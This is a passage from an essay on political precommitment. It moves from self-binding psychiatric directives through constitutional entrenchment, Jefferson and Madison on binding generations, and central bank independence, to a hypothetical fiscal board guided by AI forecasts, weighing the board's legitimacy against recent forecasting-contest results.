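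In a fair test, researchers would give everyone the same help to write a directive and randomly assign half of them to include a self-binding clause. Any difference between the groups would then be due to the clause and not to the help. The researchers would record how long treatment took to begin after the first warning signs, the total number of days under compulsion, and the losses each patient had said in advance they most wanted to avoid. They would also need to record how often clinicians overrode someone who still had capacity, and have an outsider ask the patients some months later what they thought of it.

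Such a trial would have to take place somewhere that enforces the clause, such as the Netherlands or Washington State, and could enroll only people willing to be bound. It would need several hundred participants, and Van Melle and colleagues struggled to find seven Dutch patients with a directive for their interviews.

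## Constitutions and central banks as collective self-binding

P is bound by a directive he signed himself. Political theorists have often claimed that a whole people can bind itself in a similar way. In calm times, its citizens write a constitution that protects free speech, for example, and make it harder to change than ordinary law (entrenchment). They usually also give judges the power to strike down statutes that conflict with it (judicial review). If a later majority panics and votes to close the newspapers, the judges hold it to the earlier decision, as the crew held Ulysses to his.

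The comparison is at least as old as Spinoza, whom the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Spinoza wrote that a king follows Ulysses's example when he tells his judges to apply the law even against his own orders. Friedrich Hayek applied the idea to a whole people rather than a single ruler. Consani quotes his description of a constitution as an appeal from "the people drunk to the people sober" in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy*.

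Constitutional review by courts is now very common. In 1978, only 26% of constitutions provided for a constitutional court, according to González-Ricoy's *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (2013). Of the 106 constitutions ratified between 1985 and 2008, 101 gave courts the final power of review.

### Rules that let a people decide

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asked how a government can rest on consent if its founders deliberately made the constitution hard to change. As Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes's answer was that a collection of individuals cannot act together until they have settled on a way of making decisions.

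Suppose 100 villagers vote 55 to 45 to build a bridge, and the 45 object that anything so expensive needs a two-thirds majority. The village could vote on whether to require two-thirds, but whoever loses could object to the rule used for that vote too. The villagers can't decide anything together until they fix some rule and stop reopening it. So a rule that constrains later villagers also enables them to make collective decisions.

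This is a good argument that a people needs a settled procedure, but most constitutions contain much more than that. It doesn't show that property or free speech should be protected from a majority, or even that the procedure has to be especially hard to change. Elster's *Ulises revisitado* names New Zealand as the exception to the rule that amending a constitution is harder than passing a law, and New Zealand is still able to make decisions.

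Holmes later gave up the analogy with Ulysses, calling it "abortive" in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*. His main reason was that Ulysses was already a captain whose crew obeyed his order to tie him up, whereas a people has no leader until it has rules for choosing one.

### Waldron's objections

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked the analogy between constitutions and Ulysses's self-binding in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He thinks Holmes's procedural rules are not really precommitments, because their purpose is to let people reach decisions, whatever they are, while Ulysses wanted to prevent a particular decision. Entrenched rights are also meant to prevent particular decisions, so their defenders need an argument like Ulysses's, and Waldron thinks they do not have one.

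Ulysses and P both expected to lose their judgment. But a later majority that wants to limit campaign spending in a way the founders' principles seem to forbid may still have sound judgment. Citizens of any complicated society disagree in good faith for long periods. If 60% of voters favor a principle in one generation and 45% in the next, opinion has shifted without voters losing their judgment. Waldron sees no reason to treat the first majority's view as what the people really think and the second's as an aberration.

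Ulysses gave his crew exact orders, but a constitution gives judges phrases such as "cruel punishment", and they must decide for themselves whether solitary confinement is cruel. Because they use their own judgment, Waldron argues, we cannot regard them as merely carrying out the people's instructions.

He grants that whole societies sometimes panic, but thinks a delay would deal with that and leave the majority in charge. Several countries already use delays for constitutional amendments. In Norway, as Elster notes, legislators must propose an amendment in one parliament and adopt it in another, while Sweden requires two successive parliaments to pass it.

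A delay does little to protect a minority that most voters will still dislike in four years. Waldron responds that constitution-makers should not presume that majorities will crush minorities. He calls that presumption a "predatory view of human nature" and says we should assume instead that citizens argue about justice sincerely. This assumption is generous to majorities, and people who have experienced persecution may reasonably decline to make it.

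The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman's account is one attempt to restore the contrast between sober and drunk. As González-Ricoy describes it, citizens occasionally debate fundamental questions at length and reach broad agreement. The rest of the time they pay little attention, and their representatives trade favors. The constitution protects what the people decided when they were taking politics seriously. But having reasoned better earlier is not sufficient here, just as it was not for P. Who took part in the debate would also matter a good deal.

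Waldron also argues, without relying on Ulysses, that a popular vote for judicial review doesn't make it democratic, just as a vote to set up a dictatorship wouldn't make the dictatorship democratic. He still thinks the people should have judicial review if they want it. González-Ricoy accepts the argument for political rights, such as the right to vote, which are democratic because of their content. He argues that it fails for privacy or environmental rights, which have no built-in connection with any form of government. Whether those rights are democratic depends mostly on how people adopted them.

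### Elster's retreat

Elster did much to popularize the analogy. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he suggested that some democratic institutions, including independent central banks and periodic elections, could be understood as precommitment devices. In *Ulises revisitado* he says he took the idea too seriously. His mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had helped change his mind by remarking that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster calls this extreme but thinks it is probably closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

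Periodic elections are his most embarrassing example. He had described them as a way for voters to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness, since voters cannot dismiss a representative whenever one annoys them. But no electorate ever chose periodic elections for that reason. The limit on dismissing representatives surely has more to do with what politicians wanted.

Elster's historical example is from revolutionary France. In 1789 Louis XVI twice threatened the constituent assembly with troops. The assembly won, and in the constitution of 1791 it forbade the king to bring regiments within about 59 kilometers of the legislature unless the legislature asked for them. The clause bound the king, but he had no part in writing it.

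A group that seems to be restricting itself may be restricting somebody else. Suppose 51 of 100 delegates want strong protection for property and suspect their view will soon lose ground. They use their simple majority to write the protection into the constitution and require 67 votes to remove it. A generation later, only 40 delegates in 100 agree with them, but the other 60 are too few to remove it. Elster adds that framers elected under a narrow suffrage have sometimes meant to restrict future voters. Men with property could foresee that men without it would get the vote.

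He also doubts that anything outside a society can hold it to its commitments. P can rely on a court and a hospital that exist independently of him. A society has no such outside support, apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and it can always abandon its constitution by unconstitutional means. *Parchment and Politics* asks what would make a popular president obey a rule that stands in the way of what he and most of the country want. Tocqueville, who helped to draft the French constitution of 1848, thought that very tight constraints might even backfire. Elster quotes him comparing the French to lunatics whom one should avoid tying up in case the restraint enrages them.

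Some cases still count as self-binding despite Seip's remark. Hungary's parliament created a powerful constitutional court in 1989–90 that could strike down the parliament's own laws, and in 1992 Czech legislators barred the government from running the central bank, even though that government would come from their own majority. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2009), Elster still considered it an open question whether legislatures that write constitutions bind themselves or others.

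His retreat mostly concerns history. A rule can have good effects whatever its authors wanted, and Elster separates what a constraint does from why people adopted it. Rothwell (2025) goes further and argues that both sides of the debate wrongly assume that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. That may be right about commitment in general, but P's directive has authority because P wrote it. If his brother had written it to keep P quiet, nobody would enforce it just because it worked well, or at least they would need a different justification. The same is largely true of a constitution that one group wrote to restrain another.

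### Kis's reply

Kis defends self-binding even though he accepts that later majorities can be perfectly sane and that judges are not like Ulysses's crew. He first argues that if Waldron's objections prove that courts are incompatible with self-government, they seem to prove the same of parliaments. Legislators are also a tiny fraction of the citizenry, they vote according to their own convictions, and most citizens may disagree with them on a given law. Rousseau concluded that a people who let representatives make their laws have made themselves slaves, but Waldron is a great defender of legislatures.

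Kis therefore draws a general structure from the story. Someone needs to coordinate decisions over time or with other people. Some difficulty makes certain decisions likely to go wrong, so he authorizes another agent to make sure the better ones prevail, and he keeps that agent under control. In the myth, the difficulty is a disordered mind, and Ulysses controls his crew with exact orders. Kis argues that the difficulty and the means of control can both change while the structure stays the same.

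He relies on a more reliable procedure instead of a clearer mind. An old argument holds that large groups decide best. Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But the result reverses if each person's chance falls below half. A million voters who are each right 49% of the time will almost certainly choose wrongly.

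Kis thinks individual accuracy falls as the electorate grows. Learning about pension reform takes time, and one vote in a million almost never changes the outcome, so most people sensibly spend the time on something else. Their errors do not cancel out. For example, people tend to notice public services more than the taxes that pay for them, and they misjudge the interests of groups they rarely meet. A legislator has a salary, a staff, and a vote that might matter. She also needs support from outside her natural constituency, which gives her a reason to listen to people unlike herself. So a population of sane adults has good reason to let an assembly decide.

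The assembly has a weakness of its own that a court can help offset. Suppose a legislator knows that a popular bill would wrong a small religious group. If she votes against it, she may lose her seat to someone who would do far more harm, so even an honest legislator may vote for it. Judges do not face that choice, though Kis does not claim that they are wiser than anybody else. Members of a small group can also bring a case as individuals, however few votes they have, and explain their complaint at length to people who must answer it.

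He replaces exact orders with control after the event. Voters cannot instruct a legislator, but they can remove her at the next election. Nobody can remove a judge for an unpopular ruling, but legislators can amend the constitution, or revise the law that the court rejected and try again. Several rounds of this may persuade the judges or the legislators, or slowly build a coalition large enough for an amendment.

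| Authorized body | Reason to rely on it | How those who authorized it keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Ulysses's crew | He gave the orders before he heard the song | Exact orders in advance |
| An elected assembly | Members have time, staff and votes that count | Voters can remove them |
| A constitutional court | Judges need not please voters, and individuals can bring a case | Legislators can amend the constitution or revise the law |

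This argument succeeds against the claim that self-binding makes sense only for people who expect to lose their minds. Sane people often have good reason to give up a decision, and they can keep control without giving exact orders. Waldron would have to explain why independent judgment is acceptable in a legislator but not in a judge. He could correctly reply that voters can dismiss the legislator, but that is an argument about how much control is enough.

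The reply does less to settle disagreement, because people who disagree about abortion are likely to disagree about whether a court handles abortion well. Kis answers that we can compare procedures without agreeing on their results, by looking at what the people involved know and what they stand to gain. We trust a juror more if she has no stake in the verdict. But judges have their own opinions and social circles, which the politicians who appoint them usually know something about. Kis concedes that whether judicial review produces better decisions about rights is an empirical question. Answering it would take evidence from many democracies over long periods. His argument also assumes that everyone involved is public-spirited.

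If a court deserves its power because it is more reliable, as Kis holds, the founders' decision matters much less than Ulysses's did. Citizens today have a reason to keep a more reliable court whether or not anyone authorized it two centuries ago, and the old authorization is a poor reason to put up with a court that isn't more reliable.

The strength of the control also varies greatly between countries. Kis says that amendments should be quite difficult, but within reach of a broad and lasting coalition. Marmor (2007), in *Are Constitutions Legitimate?*, describes the American constitution as one of the most robust in the world, meaning it is very hard to amend and gives judges a great deal of power. He contrasts it with section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which lets a legislature override the courts if it does so explicitly and renews the decision every five years.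 Canada clearly passes Kis's test for control, but it is much less obvious that the United States does.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Even a court that decided well would get its powers from a document that most living citizens had no chance to vote on. Tremmel, in *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts*, points out that "the people" are not the same people over time. Beck's principle that no self can bind another by its own promise posed little difficulty in P's case, but it applies literally to generations.

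In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. He started from a premise he thought self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take what it produces during one's lifetime. When a man dies, his heirs may have to pay his debts, but only because the law of their society requires it. No such law governs two successive generations, so Jefferson thought their relationship was like that between two independent nations.

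Jefferson illustrated this with an imaginary loan, in which Louis XV's generation borrowed from the bankers of Genoa and spent the money on eating and drinking. The bankers would collect no interest for 19 years, then more than 12% a year forever. Jefferson saw no reason why the next generation of Frenchmen should pay for spending that had not benefited them.

Jefferson derived the 19 years from mortality tables. He took the French naturalist Buffon's record of the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society in which that many were born each year and died at those ages. Half of the people over 21 alive on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounded up to 19 years. Since most of the adults who had made a decision would then be dead, he concluded that every debt, law and constitution naturally expires at that point, and that anyone who enforces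 it for longer does so by force and not by right.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal laws they dislike, but he denied that the power of repeal was equivalent to automatic expiry. He argued that legislatures represent people unequally, factions capture them, bribes corrupt them, and every proposal has to get past various checks. A law that expires needs active support to continue, while a law that must be repealed survives whenever its opponents fail to organize.

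The American constitution took effect in 1789. Under Jefferson's rule that every constitution expires after 19 years, it would have expired in 1808 and come up for renewal twelve times by now, including in 1865, as the Civil War was ending.

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* on 4 February 1790, politely calling the idea a great one but objecting to most of it. He argued that a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each deadline would create new factions, and if they could not agree in time, the country might have no government at all. Putting deadlines on ordinary laws would be worse, since most property rights depend on them. As the date approached, property would lose value and people would have less reason to build anything. Madison added that the factions and checks Jefferson saw as obstacles to repealing a bad law would make it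 equally hard to renew a good one.

On debts, Madison argued that the living inherit improvements to the land, such as roads and drained fields, and owe something for them. A war debt may have paid for a defense that saved people not yet born from conquest. He held that the burdens a generation passes on should not exceed the benefits, and he admitted that few public debts would meet that test.

On the question of consent, Madison argued that people tacitly assent to the laws they live under if they do not object. He thought Jefferson had to rely on tacit assent too, because without it even a majority vote would not bind the minority, or anyone who came of age the day afterward. This is a serious problem for the 19-year rule, since someone who turned 21 the week after a constitution passed would have to live under it for almost 19 years without having voted on it.

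Madison has the better argument on the practical questions, but later citizens' tacit assent is weak evidence of consent when objecting would achieve nothing, as when 60% of them could oppose a clause and still be unable to remove it. His answer is therefore more convincing for a constitution that a determined majority can amend. Jefferson's complaint about repeal still largely holds where amendment is nearly impossible.

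### Why a government might give up control of inflation

Unlike a constitution, which removes many subjects from ordinary politics at once, an independent central bank removes only monetary policy, and economists can explain fairly precisely why a government would want to give up control of it. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) describe a competent government that wants what a typical citizen wants and still ends up with inflation that helps nobody.

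Inflation is harmful, but unexpected inflation has some benefits. It can raise output and employment for a while, and it reduces the real value of what the government owes. Let π be inflation in percent and πe the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages and prices. In a simple version of the model, the government wants to minimize this loss:

loss = π²/2 − b(π − πe)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise, and b measures how much a surprise is worth. Let b = 4.

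Suppose the government chooses inflation each year after people have formed their expectations. A little more inflation adds harm at the rate π and benefit at the rate 4, so the government does best by raising inflation until π reaches 4, whatever people expected. People can work this out too, so they expect 4%. The surprise is then zero, so the country gets no benefit from its 4% inflation, and the loss is 4²/2 = 8.

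The government can't solve this problem by delivering zero inflation for a single year, either. If people expect 4% and it delivers zero, the loss is 0 − 4(0 − 4) = 16, because inflation below expectations reduces employment. The loss is smaller if the government delivers the 4% people expect.

Suppose a rule fixes inflation at zero and everyone believes it. Expected and actual inflation are both zero, and so is the loss. But once people believe the rule, breaking it becomes attractive, because 4% inflation would reduce the loss to 8 − 4(4 − 0) = −8.

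| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government chooses each year | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| Binding rule | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Government breaks a rule that people believed | 0% | 4% | −8 |

The outcome in the last row can't be repeated regularly, because people stop believing the rule and the country returns to the outcome in the first row. Economists call this problem time inconsistency because the best plan today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

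Barro and Gordon ask whether concern for its reputation could make a government keep its promises. In their main example, people who have been deceived expect the worst for one year and then trust the government again. Suppose the government gives next year's losses only 60% of the weight of this year's, perhaps because an election is coming. Breaking a promise of zero inflation would gain it 8 now and bring a loss next year that it counts as 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so it would break the promise. A promise of 1% is just credible, because the gain from breaking it is 4.5 and the weighted loss is also 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5. Reputation therefore helps, but the more short-sighted the government is, the higher the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise.

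A government can do better by handing the decision to people who gain nothing from a surprise. A board with b = 0 would choose zero inflation every year, and the public would know it. Real central banks more often aim for about 2%. The government wants the same thing at t2 as it did at t1, and the damage comes from its freedom to act on that preference. The case for binding it therefore does not depend on a disordered mind or on disagreement about what inflation is for. P's problem is different, because predicting his manias would not make them worse.

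### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Many public bodies would like to be as independent as a central bank. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes rules for when they should be. He calls a body independent if it controls its own policy instruments, its policymakers have secure jobs, and it does not depend on a yearly budget vote. He thinks citizens are entitled to a good reason for this independence, because they cannot vote out a central banker as they can a bad government.

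A society sometimes needs to make a promise its politicians will be tempted to break, as in Barro and Gordon's model. Officials who care about their professional reputation, and who do not have to win elections, can be given an incentive to keep it. This is a better reason for central bank independence than expertise, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians, as Tucker explains in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review.

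But governments are tempted to break promises about almost everything. If that temptation were enough to justify delegation, elected politicians might have very little left to do, so Tucker adds two more conditions. The public must broadly agree on the purpose, and the body must not make large choices about values or about who gets what. Price stability qualifies because hardly anyone campaigns for high and erratic inflation. Environmental policy in the United States fails the first condition because Americans are too divided about its aims. Taxes and social security fail the second because they are mostly about who gets what.

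He has further requirements for how to delegate:

- The legislature sets a clear objective after public debate, and outsiders can check whether the body is meeting it.
- A committee decides by one vote per member, and the body publishes the principles it will follow in using its discretion.
- It interferes with individual freedom no more than its objective requires.
- It is open enough about its work for the elected assembly to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal the arrangement.
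- The law settles beforehand what happens in an emergency. If the body reaches the limit of its powers, elected politicians decide whether to extend them for a time.

By these standards many existing agencies have too much freedom. Bank supervisors, for instance, usually keep the condition of individual banks secret, so nobody can judge their work until a bank collapses. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime.

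In a 2017 exchange with Tucker, the economist Larry Summers argued that the usual case for central bank independence had lost its force because inflation was now too low rather than too high. He added that monetary policy now involved choices about credit and exchange rates that normally belong to elected governments. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low interest rates are unpopular with savers, who tend to vote, and because the public would not have trusted politicians to resist inflating the debt away. He also argued that a government able to create money could tax people through inflation without the legislature's consent.

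The return of high inflation in 2021 refuted Summers's first point. His second is harder to answer, because a central bank that buys bonds on a huge scale makes asset owners wealthier, which comes close to deciding how wealth is distributed. Tucker proposes keeping such operations as limited and simple as the objective allows.

Central banks are also much less tightly bound than the analogy with Ulysses suggests. In most countries, as Elster notes, an ordinary statute rather than the constitution governs the bank, so a later majority can take back control with a single vote. The promise still has some value because repeal takes time and happens in public. If a government spent three months passing a law to regain control of interest rates, people would expect higher inflation well before it could act. The government could then no longer surprise them, and it would be choosing a loss of 8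 over a loss of zero.

So the kind of delay that Waldron recommended for panics can protect a monetary promise fairly well while leaving the final decision to the majority. It works less well for old debts. Workers can renegotiate next year's wages, but someone who bought a 20-year government bond last year cannot renegotiate the interest. Barro and Gordon estimated that one percentage point of surprise inflation would have cut the real value of the American public debt in 1981 by about $10 billion. A government with enough long-term debt could still gain from repeal, even if it announced the repeal months in advance.

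## Authorizing AI-guided institutions to overrule later majorities

People run central banks, and a later majority can usually take back the banks' powers. Citizens could instead hand a decision to an AI-guided institution, a public body in which an AI system decides or officials follow its judgment, and authorize it to overrule later majorities.

Voters at t1 would have to decide which institution may act, in what domain, what triggers its power, what it may do to later statutes, how long its power lasts, and how they can end it. The refusal comes at t2, when a later majority wants something that the authorization forbids.

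### From the vote to the first override

Imagine a country whose public debt equals 80% of its GDP, the value of what it produces in a year. GDP grows by 4% a year in money terms and the government borrows 3% of GDP a year, which keeps the debt close to 80%. Many voters worry that some future government will borrow heavily to win an election. A referendum proposes these terms:

- The domain is the total amount the government borrows. Parliament still decides what to tax and what to spend the money on.
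- The trigger is a forecast that a new statute has at least a 75% chance of pushing the debt above 90% of GDP within five years.
- An AI system makes the forecast for a fiscal board of five people, who must accept it unless they find an error in the data or the software.
- The board can stop the statute from taking effect.
- The board's power lasts eight years and then lapses unless citizens renew it.
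- A second referendum after four years lets a simple majority end the arrangement early.

The proposal passes with 58% of the vote. Two years later a new government takes office after promising a large tax cut. Parliament passes the cut by 56 votes to 44, and polls show that most people want it. It would raise borrowing from 3% of GDP a year to 7%. If growth stays at 4%, the debt exceeds 90% of GDP in the third year and reaches about 98% in the fifth. The finance minister expects lower taxes to double growth to 8%, which would keep the debt to about 85%. The AI system's forecast gives the minister's scenario little weight and puts the chance that the debt will exceed the limit at 85%. The board finds no error, so the tax cut doesn't take effect.

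The minister is optimistic, but nobody in this case has lost their judgment. The dispute is about a growth rate, and the citizens decided at t1 whose estimate would count.

Parliament might also accept the forecast and still want the tax cut, because it thinks the cut is worth a debt of 98%. That disagreement is about what matters, so a better forecast can't settle it. The citizens settled it themselves when they chose 90%, and the board would be enforcing their old preference against a new one.

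### Four strengths of power

The referendum could have given the board less power than this.

| Power | What happens to the tax cut | Is it a precommitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The board publishes its forecast and the cut takes effect on time | No |
| A veto that only delays, for nine months | The cut takes effect nine months late if parliament passes it again | Yes, but a weak one |
| A veto that two-thirds of parliament can lift | The cut fails, because 56 votes are fewer than 67 | Yes, against smaller majorities |
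| An override that stands until the term ends | The cut waits at least two years, and six if citizens keep the arrangement | Yes |

Advice is not a precommitment because it leaves the later choice open, although ignoring a public warning may embarrass a government.

A delay can be enough to deter a majority when the benefit of its choice depends on speed. A tax cut meant to win an election in June is worth much less to the government if it arrives in December. But a majority that still wants the cut after nine months will get it. The supermajority rule works like an entrenched clause in a constitution, and its effect depends on how large later majorities tend to be.

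Only the override closely resembles a self-binding directive, because the people whose refusal it anticipates cannot lift it by refusing. Its strength still depends on how the arrangement can end. If a simple majority of voters could cancel it at any time, the override would only delay them for as long as it takes to hold a referendum. If nobody could ever cancel it, Mill's objection to the slavery contract would apply. A fixed vote after four years falls between the two.

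### Knowing better and being boss

Even if the AI system is right about growth and the minister is wrong, concluding that the board should therefore prevail commits what the philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), calls the expert/boss fallacy. Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them. But he writes, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone who is right about a policy still needs a separate justification for imposing it on everyone else.

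Estlund's clearest example is religion. If knowing the truth gave people a right to rule, then whichever church was correct could rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubted it. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund made the same objection to giving economists extra votes. He thinks expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. Even a mistaken objection to that claim may count, unless it comes from a crazy or vicious point of view.

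An AI forecaster would have trouble meeting that standard, because a citizen can distrust the company that built it, or suspect that its training data favor one school of economics, without being crazy or vicious.

In a reply that Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan says the fallacy is treating expertise as a sufficient reason for power. He argues instead that uninformed and irrational voters should not have power over others. A defender of the fiscal board doesn't need so strong a claim, since everyone in the example keeps their vote.

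Estlund says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that he did not mean his question rhetorically and that there can be legitimate bosses. He points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's knowledge. Most citizens have never consented to their government in that way, but they could consent to a fiscal board, or at least vote for one.

### The argument from advance authorization

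The best case for the arrangement uses that vote to supply what expertise lacks:

1. In the named domain, majorities fail in a way that citizens can predict.
2. The AI-guided institution is more reliable there.
3. Citizens may bind their own future decisions.
4. So when the institution overrules a later majority as they authorized it to, it carries out their will.

On this argument, the board has authority because citizens chose it. Its greater knowledge is their reason for choosing it, not the source of its authority.

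Premise 1 limits the argument to a few subjects because it requires that citizens be able to describe the failure before it happens. They can do so for a government that borrows before an election and leaves later taxpayers to repay the debt. Sane and well-informed people can fall into this pattern, as they can with surprise inflation. The premise is not true of abortion or immigration, on which a later majority may simply disagree with an earlier one.

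The vote also deals with part of a problem Daniel Viehoff raises in *Authority and Expertise*. He argues that citizens of a diverse society normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert has general authority over them all. A referendum picks one forecaster for everybody, but it cannot give people who would have picked another a reason to trust the one chosen.

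In the example, 42% of voters voted no, and it is hard to see how an override carries out *their* will. Estlund argues that people who never agreed to an authority are bound as though they had, if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. He thinks this applies to a decent jury system, since everyone needs some way to try suspects and all reasonable people can see that juries do better than chance. It would be much harder to show that a citizen acts wrongly by voting against a fiscal board.

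Estlund also applies this theory only to authority, not to coercion. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain the difference with a self-driving car whose software will not exceed a certain speed. The car doesn't order its passenger to slow down. It just goes slower, and any coercion comes from the people who chose the limit. Steingrüber and Baum add that a passenger who can easily use another car isn't coerced. The fiscal board likewise doesn't give parliament orders, because the statute just has no effect, and the people who wrote and passed the terms at t1 are responsible. But unlike the passenger, citizens who dislike the result have no alternative, because there is only one national budget.

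So if the 42% are bound at all, it is for the ordinary reason that a minority has to accept the result of a fair vote. But the parliament that passed the tax cut also won a fair vote, so anyone defending premise 3 has to explain why the older result should prevail.

Estlund's account of juries is more helpful to the board when the board's forecast turns out to be wrong. A jailer who privately thinks the jury made a mistake still may not free the prisoner. The verdict binds him even if it is mistaken, partly because people can see that trials tend to reach the right answer. An override based on a bad forecast might bind parliament in the same way, but only if reasonable skeptics can check premise 2 for themselves.

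### What forecasting contests show about the second premise

People can check AI systems' forecasting skill better than they could two years ago, because these systems now compete with humans in public contests. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a gap that chance could easily explain.

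The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. Its July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, many of which concern one-off events. On questions generated from data series, including economic statistics, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

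People and machines also compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By September AI had beaten the human entrants, according to Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an *Economist* article.

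The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best human forecasters at questions of this kind, and almost certainly better than a typical legislator. But the choice of system matters a great deal. When Wilson pooled all 274 AI programs in the summer contest, they trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a statute that specified only "an AI system" could authorize a poor one.

A debt forecast takes longer to check than most contest questions. A system reaches ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, but nobody can fully score the board's forecast for five years. If the board stops the tax cut, nobody will ever learn whether the debt would have passed 90%. The invented man with six warning signs had the same problem with his early detentions. Outsiders could still score the forecasts for statutes that the board lets through. If the system gave each of ten such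 statutes a 60% chance of breaking the limit and about six did, people would have some reason to believe its 85% forecast.

Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, the board would block some harmless laws. If it blocked 20 statutes, each with an 85% chance of breaking the limit, about three of them would have stayed within it.

The contests also don't test how well a system does when its forecast decides what the law is. A government that needs a figure below 75% has a motive to manipulate the growth statistics used in the forecast, or to appoint board members who will find an error in the software. Publishing the reasoning would help. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, gives the AI systems' reasons, and records which events later happened. A fiscal board could easily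 publish the same kind of record.

A more basic difficulty is that parliament can read the forecast too. If legislators believed it and cared about the limit, they would drop the tax cut without a board to stop them. If they ignore it because an election is coming, the board helps by being independent of voters, but a board of human economists would be independent too, as Tucker's central bankers are. The results from 2026 therefore support giving an AI system an advisory role at least as well as they support an override. They strengthen the case for an override mainly by making it less likely that an independent board would be wrong.

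### Proposals for binding and non-binding roles

Writing about AI uses the Ulysses story in different ways. In some of it, AI's promised breakthroughs are the Sirens' song, and a "Ulysses pact" would bind companies and governments now so that the temptation doesn't lead them into danger later. Such a pact could consist entirely of human rules enforced by human officials, and the case for it has no bearing on whether an AI system should be able to overrule a parliament. In the case of the fiscal board, AI is instead part of the crew that keeps Ulysses tied to the mast.

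*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) puts organizations such as AI companies in Ulysses's position and the public in the crew's. It describes levels at which an organization gives up more and more of its power to democratic processes such as citizens' assemblies. At the first level, an assembly only informs the company. At the second, the assembly's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance, and at the third, the company has no veto. At the fourth, the company also commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition is met. At the fifth, democratic bodies decide when and how to use these processes.

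The power moves in the opposite direction from the fiscal board's, but the steps are much the same, and two points from the framework are useful here. First, a binding power can last for a fixed period, such as two years. Second, an organization should not move to a higher level while the process is still poor, because it may then bind itself to a bad decision.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue directly against binding roles. They study AI systems that gather people's opinions and summarize what a population wants, and they ask why a very good one shouldn't replace voting. In a story by Isaac Asimov, a computer called Multivac interviews one citizen a year and then decides who should run the country. Revel and Pénigaud would let such systems inform citizens and put pressure on governments, but not decide for them. They give several reasons:

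- Everyone can follow how a count of votes treats people equally, but hardly anyone can follow how a language model weighs their words, and people cannot give informed consent to what they don't understand.
- A model is not morally responsible for its output, so citizens cannot hold it to account as they can an official.
- Legitimate authority depends on an authorization that people can withdraw. If they believe a system is wiser than any of them, nobody will seem qualified to object to it, and the authorization becomes unconditional in practice.

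The objection about understanding is weaker against the fiscal board than against Multivac. A voter who doesn't know how the model works can still understand the rule that a forecast above 75% stops a statute, and can look up how often past forecasts came true. The five board members are also accountable for what the board does, although they can truthfully say the law required them to accept the forecast.

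The worry about deference is more serious. The referendum after four years keeps the authorization formally conditional. But if the system's record by then is better than any economist's, and it forecasts that ending the arrangement would be ruinous, many voters might feel unable to disagree, even if they wanted the tax cut and thought it worth the debt. The board's defenders would have to keep reminding voters that the system was never meant to judge whether the debt was worth it, but they would have little incentive to do so because they want to keep the board.

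Steingrüber and Baum, writing about who should choose the values of AI systems, favor combining expert judgment with public participation and adding safeguards against relying on a single AI system. Applied to the fiscal board, this might mean that two independently built systems must agree before the board could stop a statute. This would probably reduce mistaken overrides, but by less if both systems had learned from the same data.

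### AI systems in government office

Three governments have given AI systems a formal place in their institutions, and none of these comes close to an override.

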